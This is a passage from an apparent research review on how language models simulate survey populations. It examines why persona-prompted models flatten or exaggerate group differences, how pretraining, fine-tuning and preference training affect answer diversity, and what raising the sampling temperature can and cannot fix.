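On other questions, a persona has little visible effect. Taday Morocho and colleagues compared accuracy with and without a persona on 31 World Values Survey questions, using American participants. Accuracy barely changed on most questions but shifted a lot on a few, such as confidence in the United Nations. Even where accuracy was similar, the answers may have changed, because a persona could correct some and spoil as many others.

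When a persona changes a model's answers only slightly, the model may be right, because the groups themselves may differ little. Czolgowski and Iyasele summarise a study by Hu and Collier of how people label texts in tasks that call for personal judgement. In most of these tasks, attributes such as gender, age and education explained less than 10 percent of the variance.

Wang and colleagues' experiment fits this. Their models' responses differed far less between identities when the models judged whether messages were toxic, or rewrote gloomy messages, than when they discussed politics or life in America. Group members' answers also differed least from those of outsiders imitating them on the toxicity and rewriting tasks. Small differences between personas are therefore evidence of shrinkage only if the real groups differ more.

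### Do models separate the right groups?

A model could get the average size of group differences right and still separate the wrong groups. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* They defined groups by up to four attributes, such as age, education and religion, and used existing human data to measure the distance between each pair of groups, meaning how much they disagreed. They then had models simulate both groups in the pairs that disagreed most. If the models preserved the pattern, the simulated distances would correlate strongly with the human ones.

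The correlations were weak or negative. Across six models, they ranged from −0.26 to 0.30 for American political opinions and from −0.30 to 0.09 for moral dilemmas. For ratings of how appealing websites look, they ranged across four models from −0.37 for GPT-4o to 0.10 for a version of Llama.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues interpret this as a collapse of the differences between groups. The correlations do not establish that, because they do not depend on the overall size of the distances. Tripling every simulated distance would leave them unchanged. Selecting only pairs that disagree strongly also makes a high correlation harder to achieve, since the human distances then vary less. The results do suggest that the models often separate the wrong groups, which is consistent with the errors Chen and colleagues found in the order of groups.

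The two studies seem to disagree about politics. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that adding political identity or income to other attributes often made simulated answers less faithful and the personas more alike inside the model. Chen and colleagues found that simulated answers differed too much by political view. Both findings can be true, because exaggerating political differences also makes answers less faithful. The test of similarity inside the model also used questions about advertising, web design and lifestyle, where a political label may have little influence.

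### How typical answers can produce both errors

Chen and colleagues suggest that models respond to a profile with a stereotyped, "typical" answer. They did not test this explanation separately, but arithmetic shows that it could produce exaggeration, shrinkage and flattening.

Suppose 55 percent of group A and 45 percent of group B answer yes to a yes-or-no question. The gap is 10 percentage points, and if the groups are the same size, membership explains only 1 percent of the variance in answers. If a model gives every persona the most common answer in its group, every simulated member of A says yes and every simulated member of B says no. The gap grows to 100 points, membership explains all of the variance, and answers no longer vary within either group.

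The same rule can also erase a difference. If 85 percent of group A and 65 percent of group B say yes, yes is the most common answer in both groups, so every persona says yes and the real 20-point gap disappears. The variety within each group is lost here too.

So flattening occurs in both cases, but whether it erases or exaggerates the differences between groups depends on whether the groups have different typical answers. This would explain why models often exaggerate differences when given political labels. "Liberal" and "conservative" suggest opposite answers to many questions, even where real liberals and conservatives mostly agree. In a labelling task, the typical answer is usually the same for everyone. Country prompts fall in between, because they change the typical answer but often leave it too close to the Western default.

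The answer a model gives as typical of a group may not be the group's most common answer. Chen and colleagues also built a simple lookup table that predicts each person's answer by taking the most common one among real people with similar attributes. It predicted 59 percent of the individual answers in the American survey correctly. With the single-answer prompt, three of the four models came close, at 56 to 59 percent, and the smallest reached 50 percent. In the World Values Survey, the table was right 39 percent of the time and the models only 17 to 25 percent. The table also gives similar people identical answers, so a lack of variety cannot explain why the models did worse, and the answers they gave as typical were often wrong.

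Czolgowski and Iyasele asked Bielik, a Polish model, to answer as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education and rate how important God is on a scale from 1 to 10. The model chose 5 in 90 percent of its answers. Among real men fitting this description, the most common answer was 10, chosen by 37 percent.

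## Why are the answers of aligned models so uniform?

A model flattens a group when it gives every persona the group's typical answer. Some researchers attribute these typical answers to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and others to the later stages, in which developers turn it into an assistant. The cause affects whether a higher temperature can help. If a model never learned how people disagree, a higher temperature cannot restore that disagreement. If it did learn this but later training made most of the answers improbable, a higher temperature might make them probable again.

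### Does text prediction favour the most likely answer?

Wang and colleagues attribute this uniformity to the way models learn to predict text. For each token in the training text, the cross-entropy loss is −log q, where q is the probability the model gave that token. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss. They argue that such a loss rewards models for producing the more likely output, which discourages a wide range of answers.

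The arithmetic does not support this. Suppose 70 percent of people answer yes to a question and 30 percent answer no. If a model gives yes the probability q, its expected loss is

L(q) = −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q).

| Probability the model gives to "yes" | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 |

The loss is lowest when the model matches the true split. Overconfidence raises the loss because 30 percent of the time the correct answer is one to which the model gave a low probability. In general, the expected loss equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones and is zero only when the two are identical.

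Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, turned this argument into a theorem about variety. They measure uniformity by the collision probability C, the chance that two answers agree, which is 1 minus the probability of differentiation. For the 70/30 split it is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. If p stands for people's answers and q for the model's, then

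|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q).

A model whose loss is close to the minimum therefore cannot give answers that are much more uniform or much more varied than people's. In the example, a model that gives yes a probability of 0.9 has a collision probability of 0.82. This is 0.24 higher than the collision probability for people, which is within the theorem's limit of 0.39.

Training data is limited, and the resulting random error tends to make a model too uniform. Suppose the correct probability is 0.7, but the model is equally likely to learn 0.6 or 0.8, depending on which people happen to be in the data. It is right on average, but the average collision probability is 0.60 instead of 0.58. Other errors can have the opposite effect. When Skobelev and colleagues trained thousands of small models on artificial languages, some came out too uniform and others too varied.

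They also tested four small instruction-tuned models, which are trained further on example requests and answers. Each model answered questions from three large surveys, with persona prompts that described demographic groups. The researchers read the probabilities of the answer options directly, which corresponds to a temperature of 1. For three of the models, two simulated answers typically agreed 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the answers of two real group members. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started near the human level.

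The researchers then trained all four models on real people's answers, using the ordinary cross-entropy loss. After training on a few examples, Qwen3.5-2B became much more uniform than people. Beyond about 3,000 examples, the typical rate of agreement was within 10 percent of the human rate for every model on every survey. If the loss caused flattening, more training with it should not have removed the flattening.

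Base models, which have only been pretrained, also don't show the expected uniformity. *User Simulation via Language Models* (Kang, 2026) compared seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Each model took the place of one person in real conversations, including some from Reddit, and continued them. If a model matched human writing perfectly, people's words would on average be as predictable to it as its own. Kang measured unpredictability as the average of −log q per token, where q is the probability the model assigns to the token.

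| Model, on Reddit conversations | Its own text | People's text |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B, base | 2.85 | 2.37 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, instruction-tuned | 2.35 | 2.60 |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 3.05 | 2.59 |
| Qwen3-14B, after further training | 1.19 | 4.45 |

The base models' text was somewhat less predictable than people's, so if anything they varied too much. After further training, the models' text became more predictable than people's, and for Qwen the difference was very large. However, these figures cover Reddit writers as a whole, and a model can reproduce that mixture without linking answers to the right groups.

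### Text rarely names its author

Part of Wang and colleagues' argument still holds, namely that training text rarely comes with the author's demographic identity. Where a phrase such as "the Asian person" appears, the text is often about the group, and the author may well be an outsider. A model with the lowest possible loss therefore learns what usually follows such a phrase in writing, which may differ from what members of the group would say. If outsiders keep repeating the same few themes, the model learns a narrow range of answers even though it predicts the text correctly.

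Wang and colleagues tested part of this explanation with the answers they had collected from outsiders. They used six measures of similarity and four models, for 24 comparisons per persona. On the question about life in America, the White persona's answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The same was true in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. Wang and colleagues suggest that White people seldom mention their own race, so much of the text that mentions it comes from others. Replacing the label "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought the answers closer to those of real Black men. This fits the explanation, because authors' names often accompany their text.

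Missing labels in the training text explain why answers are wrong better than they explain why answers are uniform. They also can't explain why a model's answers become more uniform after pretraining, since the base model learned from the same unlabelled text.

### How preference training concentrates probability

Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant in several steps. They begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict example answers, again with the cross-entropy loss. Then, in preference training, people or another AI model compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns from these comparisons to give each answer a score, called the reward. The developers then train the assistant to produce answers with high rewards, with a penalty for moving away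 from the reference model, the model as it was before this step.

Write π(y) for the probability of a whole answer y, π_ref(y) for its probability in the reference model and r(y) for its reward. Training looks for the π that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π‖π_ref),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

β scales the reward as temperature scales token scores, so a small β turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability.

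Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of two answers where 51 percent of raters prefer the first. In the standard model of such comparisons, the difference in reward is log(51/49), or about 0.04. If the reference model gives both answers the same probability, the trained model's probability of giving the first answer depends on β.

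| Strength of the penalty, β | Probability of the first answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 |
| no penalty | 1.00 |

With no penalty, an almost even split among raters becomes complete uniformity.

Xiao and colleagues mainly argue that the problem persists even if β is 1 and the reward describes the raters' preferences perfectly. The formula multiplies the reference model's odds for an answer by the raters' odds. If the reference model gives two answers probabilities of 90 and 10 percent, and the raters prefer the first 70 to 30, the trained model gives the first about 95 percent, which is more lopsided than either. If the raters prefer the second answer 70 to 30, the trained model still gives the first 79 percent. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, an answer with almost no probability in the reference model stays improbable however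 many raters prefer it.

Researchers found the conditions for collapse in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. When they compared two random answers to the same prompt, the reference model often gave nearly all the probability to one of them, while the reward was more evenly balanced. They suspect length is part of the reason, because every extra token lowers an answer's probability, so a long answer is usually far less probable than a short one. If so, this cause of collapse matters more for paragraphs than for one-token survey answers.

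Even a model that matched the raters' preferences perfectly would not restore a group's variety of opinion. Raters judge which answer is better for an assistant to give, and they can prefer a clear, polite answer even when they disagree with the opinion in it. The formula doesn't include how many members of a group hold each opinion.

### When temperature would be an exact remedy

Raters may also prefer familiar text. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this typicality bias and connects it with psychological research finding that people like familiar things more and find easily processed statements more believable.

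To test the idea, they used HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each answer's correctness and helpfulness separately. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness rating. The answer with the higher probability under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated strength of this effect, α, was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5. But probable text may also be clearer or better organised, so part of the effect could reflect the raters' good judgement instead of bias.

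The consequences for variety follow from the formula for preference training. Suppose the reward is the real usefulness of an answer, u(y), plus a bonus for typical text:

r(y) = u(y) + α log π_ref(y).

Substituting this into the solution gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(y)/β).

Among answers that are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all and cancels out. What remains is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β.

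When α is positive, γ is greater than 1, and training makes already probable answers more probable. For example, if α equals β, then γ is 2, and a 70/30 split in the reference model becomes 84/16 after training.

Raising the temperature reverses this. Dividing the scores by a temperature T is the same as raising the probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1. When T equals γ, the exponents γ and 1/γ cancel, which restores the reference model's probabilities exactly. In the example, a temperature of 2 turns 84/16 back into 70/30. This is the best theoretical argument for raising the temperature, although doing so restores the variety of the reference model, which may not match that of people.

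In practice, raters rarely find all answers equally useful. When usefulness differs, a temperature of γ gives

π_ref(y) × exp(u(y)/(α + β)),

so the raters' preferences still influence the result, only less strongly. If they favoured moderate opinions, the simulated answers remain too moderate, and by an amount that varies from question to question. The higher temperature also weakens the effect of training on answers that raters had good reason to reject, such as errors and nonsense.

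The derivation also treats each answer as a single unit, but software applies temperature to one token at a time. Suppose a reference model outputs yes in one fixed wording 40 percent of the time and no in six different wordings, each 10 percent of the time. The first token determines whether the answer is yes or no.

| Stage | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 40% | 60% |
| After preference training with γ = 2 | 73% | 27% |
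| Temperature 2 applied to whole answers | 40% | 60% |
| Temperature 2 applied token by token | 62% | 38% |

Training turns the majority opinion into a minority one because its probability is split among six wordings, each improbable on its own. Applying a temperature of 2 to each token raises the majority opinion's share from 27% to 38%, so it remains the less likely answer. The temperature has no effect on the choice among the six wordings, which are already equally likely. One-token multiple-choice answers avoid the split among wordings, but not the problem of unequal rewards.

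The sharpening in real models can also be far stronger than in these examples. *Verbalized Sampling* describes a mild power law, but in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models gave the same option in more than 94 percent of calls on prompts where every option should have been equally likely. On some of these prompts, the scores differed by more than 14, which means odds of over a million to one. At a temperature of 2, the odds would still be about 1,100 to one.

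### Ten models in pairs

These formulas describe what preference training can do in theory. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) examines what it does in practice by comparing ten open models with 7 billion parameters each, arranged in five pairs. In each pair, one model had received preference training that the other lacked. Four of the aligned models had learned from AI preferences, and the fifth, Llama 2 Chat, had learned from human ones. The "non-aligned" models were mostly instruction-tuned, and only Llama 2 was a base model.

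One task used 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation". In an earlier study, people had twice chosen the colour they most associated with each word from 88 options. The models instead wrote a colour code, twice for each of 150 simulated people. Murthy and colleagues compared the distance between one person's two choices with the distance between different people's choices. The score is high if people hold different but stable associations, because the second distance is then larger. If everyone is guessing, the two distances are about the same on average. The human score was 15.82.

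The other task used questions about animals and American politicians, such as "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" A statistical model grouped the answers and estimated the probability that a population has more than one concept of a word. Among people, this probability averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians.

Murthy and colleagues tried to create varied populations in two ways. They raised the temperature from each model's default, between 0.7 and 1.0, to 1.5 and 2.0. Separately, they kept the default temperature and put different texts before the question: a persona (race, gender, home town, age and occupation), an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, or the same kind of sentence with its words shuffled.

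| Estimated effect on the diversity score | Colours | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Preference training | −0.495 | −0.079 |
| Changing the prompt | +0.294 | +0.019 |
| Raising the temperature | +0.093 | −0.018 |

All six effects were statistically significant. No model came near the human score for colours, and only a few non-aligned models reached the human level on the similarity task. Aligned models were generally at least as uniform as their non-aligned counterparts, except for the Gemma pair at some temperatures. Unlike people, the models did not show more variety about politicians than about animals.

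On the colour task, preference training lowered the score by about 3 percent of the human value, so most of the gap between models and people must have another cause. Prompts and temperature had even smaller effects. Their exact ratio depends on how the regression coded the conditions, but neither came close to producing human variety. Unrelated and shuffled sentences increased variety more than personas did, which suggests that much of the gain was noise. On the similarity task, two simulated people agreed no more often than two real people, who agreed half the time, but the simulated people's disagreements rarely formed distinct points of view.

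The experiment reveals less about base models than its design suggests, because Murthy and colleagues excluded Llama 2 from both tasks after it gave too many invalid answers. They also excluded the instruction-tuned model Tulu from the colour task. The remaining pairs show the effect of preference training on models that had already learned to follow instructions, but not how much variety the instruction tuning had removed.

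### Which stage of training removes the variety?

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares 13 copies of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The model's developers released copies from every stage of its training, which allowed the researchers to locate where variety was lost. They tested the copies on 15 tasks, including summaries, stories, mathematics and questions about contested values. For each prompt, they sampled 16 answers and measured the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The table shows the changes, in percentage points of the base model's variety, for a version that writes out its reasoning before answering and a version that answers directly.

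| Stage | Reasoning version | Direct version |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| Preference training | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | +4 | −5 |
| Variety left | 38% | 34% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed the most variety in both versions. This stage uses the cross-entropy loss, which trains a model to match the spread of its examples, and the reasoning version's examples came from only two other AI models. The direct version learned from a wider range of sources and lost less variety at this stage. The comparison is not clean, because developers built the direct version from the already narrowed reasoning version, so its examples brought some variety back. The direct version then entered preference training with more variety left and lost more during that stage.

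Copies of the base model trained with reinforcement learning alone, without example answers or preference pairs, kept 93 percent of its variety on average. However, they were much less reliable than the finished reasoning version. On school mathematics problems, they were right on 50 to 61 percent of first attempts, compared with 93 percent for the finished version.

Variety in wording often stayed level or rose while variety in meaning fell. In story writing, the wording score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in the reasoning version, while the distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone reading a few of these stories could easily overlook the loss. Karouzos and colleagues also had the reasoning version answer without writing out its reasoning, which lowered its accuracy but did not restore variety. They conclude that the narrowing is in the model rather than in the format of its answers.

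Their study used no personas or human answers, and it covered one family of models at a temperature of 0.6. But it helps explain why Wizard Vicuna Uncensored also gave flat answers, even though Wang and colleagues included it as a model without alignment. That model had still learned from example answers, so its flatness is evidence against preference training as the only cause, but we can infer little from it about base models. Wang and colleagues themselves attribute the especially flat answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to alignment.

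### Several views in one longer answer

Aligned models may have kept the variety and only present it differently. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared the base model Llama 2 with Llama 2 Chat on 434 controversial questions and 50 other open-ended ones. On the controversial questions, the share of words that two answers had in common rose from 0.17 in the base model to 0.36 in the chat model, and the average answer length rose from 37 words to 412.

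Lake and colleagues found that one long answer from the chat model often contained points that the base model made only across several short ones. The points the chat model left out came mostly from answers that GPT-4 had rated unhelpful. On questions of opinion, the base model usually answered yes or no, whereas most of the chat model's answers presented both sides, and its repeated answers to the same question agreed with each other more often. They call this a shift from distributional pluralism, where different answers give different views, to Overton pluralism, where each answer gives the range of reasonable views.

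Length cannot explain all of the similarity. GPT-3.5's answers to the controversial questions averaged only 98 words but were even more similar, with a score of 0.45. Removing bad answers does not explain all of it either. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, the portion of the loss in variety that remained ranged from less than 10 percent on one programming test to 83 percent on a test of following instructions. For mathematics it was 57 to 64 percent. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 also lost 78 percent of the base model's variety on a set of prompts about contested values, where there are no incorrect answers to remove.

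An answer that covers both sides can help someone who wants advice, but a survey needs each respondent's own view. A multiple-choice question allows only one opinion, and Wang and colleagues usually asked for only four or five sentences. On the ideology scale they used to rate political answers, a paragraph that gave both sides equal weight would fall near the middle. A hundred such paragraphs would look like answers from a hundred moderates, even if the group consisted of two opposing camps.

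## What can a change of temperature do in principle?

Temperature affects only how a model's probabilities turn into answers, so its effect on a multiple-choice question can be calculated exactly. The main example in this section uses invented numbers. Its imaginary model makes two errors that researchers have found in real models: its answers vary too little within each group and differ too much between groups.

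### Two personas on a five-point scale

Suppose a question has five possible answers, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For persona A, the model gives these answers probabilities of 0.01, 0.03, 0.06, 0.80 and 0.10. For persona B, the probabilities are reversed: 0.10, 0.80, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. A usually agrees and B usually disagrees. Half of the simulated respondents are A and half are B.

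Raising the temperature to 2 means taking the square root of each probability and rescaling. For A, the square roots are 0.10, 0.17, 0.24, 0.89 and 0.32, which sum to 1.73. Dividing by the sum gives 0.06, 0.10, 0.14, 0.52 and 0.18. A temperature of 4 uses the fourth root. As the temperature rises without limit, every answer's probability approaches 0.20.

The last row of the table shows an equally imaginary result for real members of the two groups.

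| Temperature | Variance within each group | Gap between group means | Variance explained by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 1.90 | 71% |
| 2 | 1.14 | 1.33 | 28% |
| 4 | 1.64 | 0.75 | 8% |
| Infinity | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| People | 1.20 | 0.60 | 7% |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 brings the variance almost up to the human level and shrinks the exaggerated gap between the groups, but no single temperature matches both human values. The variance reaches the human level of 1.2 at a temperature of about 2.1, when the gap is still 1.27, more than twice the human gap of 0.6. The gap doesn't fall to 0.6 until the temperature is slightly above 5, and by then the variance is 1.74, or 45 percent too high. Raising the temperature further makes the gap smaller than the real difference between the groups.

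This problem does not show up in the explained variance, which at a temperature of 4 is 8 percent, close to the 7 percent for people. The groups are still too far apart and the answers within them vary too much, but these two errors nearly cancel in the ratio.

The outcome depends on the model's original probabilities. Suppose the probabilities for A are instead 0.01, 0.04, 0.64, 0.26 and 0.05, again with the mirror image for B. The gap is then correct at 0.6, but the variance within each group is only 0.45. A temperature of 2.5 raises the variance to 1.18 and lowers the gap only to 0.55, and both figures are close to the human result. So temperature can work fairly well when a model has roughly the right averages but too little variance within each group. Sharpening that a temperature change can exactly undo is a special case of this. If a model already places the groups too close together,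 as with many country prompts, a higher temperature usually makes that error worse.

### The pull towards the middle of the scale

The gap shrinks because both group means move towards 3. For persona A, the mean falls from 3.95 at a temperature of 1 to 3.67 at 2 and 3.37 at 4. The share of A's answers that are 4 or 5 falls from 90 percent to 70 and then 55 percent. A researcher who raised the temperature only to get more varied answers would also change the estimated share of the group that agrees.

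Abels and colleagues point out that this happens generally on ordered scales. The expected answer is the average of the options, weighted by their probabilities, so flattening the probabilities tends to move it towards the centre of the scale. This distorts the results most on questions where people's true average lies near one end, such as how important family is to them.

Raising the temperature can also move the mean away from 3 at first. If a model gives 4 a probability of 90 percent and 5 a probability of 10 percent, with practically nothing on the other options, a temperature of 2 changes the split to 75/25 and raises the mean from 4.10 to 4.25. The other options gain enough probability to bring the mean back towards 3 only at much higher temperatures. The direction of the error can therefore differ between questions at the same temperature.

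Lowering the temperature also distorts averages, because it moves them towards the most likely answer. Abels and colleagues compared simulated country averages with those in the World Values Survey and found that temperatures below 1 increased the error for every type of prompt they tested. A temperature of 1 is not necessarily correct, but any other temperature changes the model's estimate of the average as well as the spread. Abels and colleagues propose a correction that keeps the average fixed.

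### Near-certain answers hardly move

Temperature has little effect when a model is almost certain. Suppose two possible answers have scores that differ by 10. At a temperature of 1, the odds in favour of the first are e¹⁰, or 22,026 to 1. A temperature of 2 halves the difference to 5, but the odds are still 148 to 1. Among 100 simulated respondents, the second answer would appear less than once on average.

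A high enough temperature would make the second answer common, and a temperature of about 7.2 would turn those odds into an 80/20 split. But researchers normally use one temperature for a whole questionnaire, and 7.2 would change an 80/20 split on another question to 55/45. A temperature high enough to correct the model's most uniform answers would therefore nearly erase the information in its answers to other questions.

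Real models can be this certain about questions on which people disagree. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) compared models with human respondents using World Values Survey data from twelve countries. One question asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). A version of the open model Tulu 3 that Ziaei had trained further on survey answers chose 1 for all 1,544 simulated respondents given this question. Among real Kenyans, the mean was 3.44 and the standard deviation was 2.95.

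These 1,544 answers came from a temperature of 0, at which a model always picks its most likely answer, so they don't show how certain the model was. Ziaei therefore tested temperatures up to 1 on 10,000 respondent-question pairs. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed 3.7 percent of the Tulu model's answers and increased their standard deviation from 0.50 to only 0.51 times the human value. For a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, it changed 7.1 percent of the answers and increased the ratio from 0.62 to 0.65.

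The test did not cover temperatures above 1, so it doesn't rule out a larger effect there. If 3.7 percent of answers differ from the most likely one, the most likely answer has an average probability of about 0.96. With just one alternative, a temperature of 2 would reduce 0.96 to about 0.83, a noticeable change. But an average can combine many cases where one answer is almost certain with a few where the probability is evenly split, and a higher temperature would then mostly affect the few.

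The Kenyan figures also show that researchers who judge a temperature by the spread alone can miss a large error in the mean. If a model chose each of the ten points with equal probability, the standard deviation would be 2.87, almost the same as among the Kenyans, but the mean would be 5.5 instead of 3.44. The model would greatly overstate how acceptable Kenyans find domestic violence.

### Errors add up in long answers

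A model makes a random draw for every token it writes. Suppose each draw has a 1 percent chance of producing an unsuitable token. A 100-token paragraph then has a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing at least one. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar calculation with a 3 percent chance over 500 tokens, which makes at least one unsuitable token practically certain.

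A higher temperature increases the chance of sampling an unsuitable token at each step, and the size of the vocabulary makes this increase much larger than on a five-point scale. Suppose one suitable token has a probability of 99 percent, and 50,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 1 percent equally. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to total 100 percent, which raises the smallest probabilities the most in proportion. The unsuitable tokens then have a combined probability of 96 percent.

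Real probabilities are less even, but measurements show the same effect. For the prompt "The capital of France is", *Min-k Sampling* (2026) reports that the probability of "Paris" falls from 0.498 at a temperature of 1 to 0.0003 at 5, where the much less suitable "one" has a probability of 0.0002. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) examined a single step in a science-fiction story by Llama 3.1 8B. The number of top tokens needed to cover 90 percent of the probability rose from 4 at a temperature of 1 to 51,845 at 2.

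*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) notes that models also estimate the probabilities of these very unlikely tokens least reliably. A higher temperature therefore gives more weight to the model's least reliable estimates. The unlikely words it adds to an answer are not necessarily the words that people with unusual opinions would use.

The 63 percent figure assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every token and equally harmful. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that this overstates the danger. They cite earlier work suggesting that only 5 to 10 percent of tokens depend on distant context, such as those that settle a fact or change the topic. The others become more predictable as a text goes on, and many errors are harmless, such as a synonym or a small grammatical mistake. If only 10 of the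 100 tokens mattered, a 1 percent error rate would give about a 10 percent chance of a serious error.

That argument helps explain why long answers usually hold together at ordinary settings. It is less reassuring at high temperatures, which raise the error rate for all tokens. Errors can also cause further errors, because the model uses its own text as context for what follows. Roush and colleagues think that each error pushes the model further from familiar text, until it cannot recover. They had ten models continue stories to 16,000 tokens and had another model rate the text from 1 to 10. With top-p at 0.9, a common setting, the openings scored around 5 at a temperature of 1 but no more than 2 at a temperature of 2, where the researchers called them "word salad".

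The temperature can therefore be raised less for a paragraph than for a multiple-choice answer. If researchers read the probabilities of the answer options directly, as Abels and colleagues did, unsuitable tokens do not enter the calculation. In free text, a temperature high enough to change which opinions the model expresses may also spoil its sentences.

### Random variation and lasting differences between people

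Real people differ from one another in lasting ways. Someone who distrusts the police today will probably distrust them next month and may also distrust the courts. Raising the temperature makes each draw more random but does not create lasting differences of this kind, so a simulated respondent who expresses distrust in one answer may express trust when asked again.

Suppose we ask everyone in the constructed example the same question twice, each time in a new conversation. The only lasting difference is between A and B, so within each group the first answer does not help to predict the second at any temperature. In the whole sample, the correlation between the two sets of answers, which is the test-retest reliability, equals the share of variance that the group explains. It is 0.71 at a temperature of 1, 0.28 at 2 and 0.08 at 4. The temperature that brings the variance close to the human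 level reduces the reliability by more than half.

Suchecki and Florès measured how much of the variation in a real model's answers is stable. They gave GPT-5-mini 1,000 personas and, at temperature 1, asked each persona the same 15 questions three times in separate conversations. On average, stable differences between personas accounted for 82.5 percent of the variance in answers to a question, and changes between runs accounted for the other 17.5 percent. The variance between runs was equivalent to about two-thirds of the variance that the personas' attributes did not explain. Most of the apparent individuality among simulated people with similar profiles was therefore probably random.

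Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much randomness would be needed, with no other change, to restore the human level of variance. In units where the human variance is 1, the model's stable variance was about 0.52 and its run-to-run variance about 0.10. To bring the total to 1, the run-to-run variance would have to rise to 0.48, almost five times its original size. Only 52 percent of the variance would then be stable. This estimate is optimistic, because a higher temperature would usually also shrink the stable differences between personas.

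*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) notes that a higher temperature adds variation unrelated to what a question is meant to measure. People's answers contain noise too, so a researcher could choose a temperature that made the model's answers as reliable as people's. But the stable variation in the model's answers would still consist of differences between personas, without the lasting differences among people who share a profile.

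Murthy and colleagues suggest why added randomness is a poor substitute for differences between people. A higher temperature makes a model's answers more random on every subject, whereas people differ in how uncertain they are about particular subjects.

### Noise weakens the links between answers

Surveys often serve to find out which attitudes go together, for example whether people who trust their neighbours also welcome immigrants. Random noise weakens such links in a predictable way. Write each answer as a stable part plus noise:

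X = S + e, Y = U + f.

If the noise terms e and f are independent of each other and of the stable parts, they do not change the covariance, which measures how much the two answers vary together. They do increase the variance of each answer. A correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so it must fall. Reliability is the stable share of an answer's variance, which gives

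observed correlation = stable correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y).

*Reliability and statistical power* traces this result to the psychologist Charles Spearman. If the stable correlation is 0.4 and both reliabilities are 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.4 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.2. Collecting more simulated respondents makes the estimate of 0.2 more precise but does not move it closer to 0.4.

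Raising the temperature also weakens comparisons between groups. In *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025) show that when group membership is known, random error leaves the average gap unchanged but makes it smaller relative to the spread of answers. Temperature does more damage than ordinary measurement error because it also moves the means. In the two-persona example, the gap is 3.1 standard deviations at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, it would fall to 1.8 if only the spread increased, but it falls to about 1.3 because the means change too.

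A simulation can look more realistic on each question while the correlations between its answers get worse. Any source of randomness can increase the variance of the answers to one question, but correlations depend on which answers belong to the same person. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which simulated experiments on how people make business decisions, found that higher temperatures broadened the models' answers and brought their distributions closer to people's. This helps someone who needs the distribution of a single answer, but it does not show that each simulated person's answers fit together.

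Even on a single question, a model's answers can have the same variance as people's answers but a different distribution. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, Lee and Wang (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B six questions about decision-making without giving it a persona. It chose the midpoint of a five-point scale for 60 percent of its answers and one of the two ends for the rest. The variance was still similar to that of real people, who used the whole scale.

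Weaker correlations could in principle be an improvement, because simulated answers are often too strongly correlated. Suchecki and Florès found that some of a simulated respondent's answers predict the rest better than a real person's do. By their measure, answers to the 15 questions varied in about five independent ways in the models and nearly ten among people. But if all the answers are equally reliable, noise weakens every correlation in the same proportion. If a model gives one correlation as 0.8 when it should be 0.4, and correctly gives another as 0.4, reliabilities of 0.5 halve both. This corrects the first but reduces the second to 0.2.

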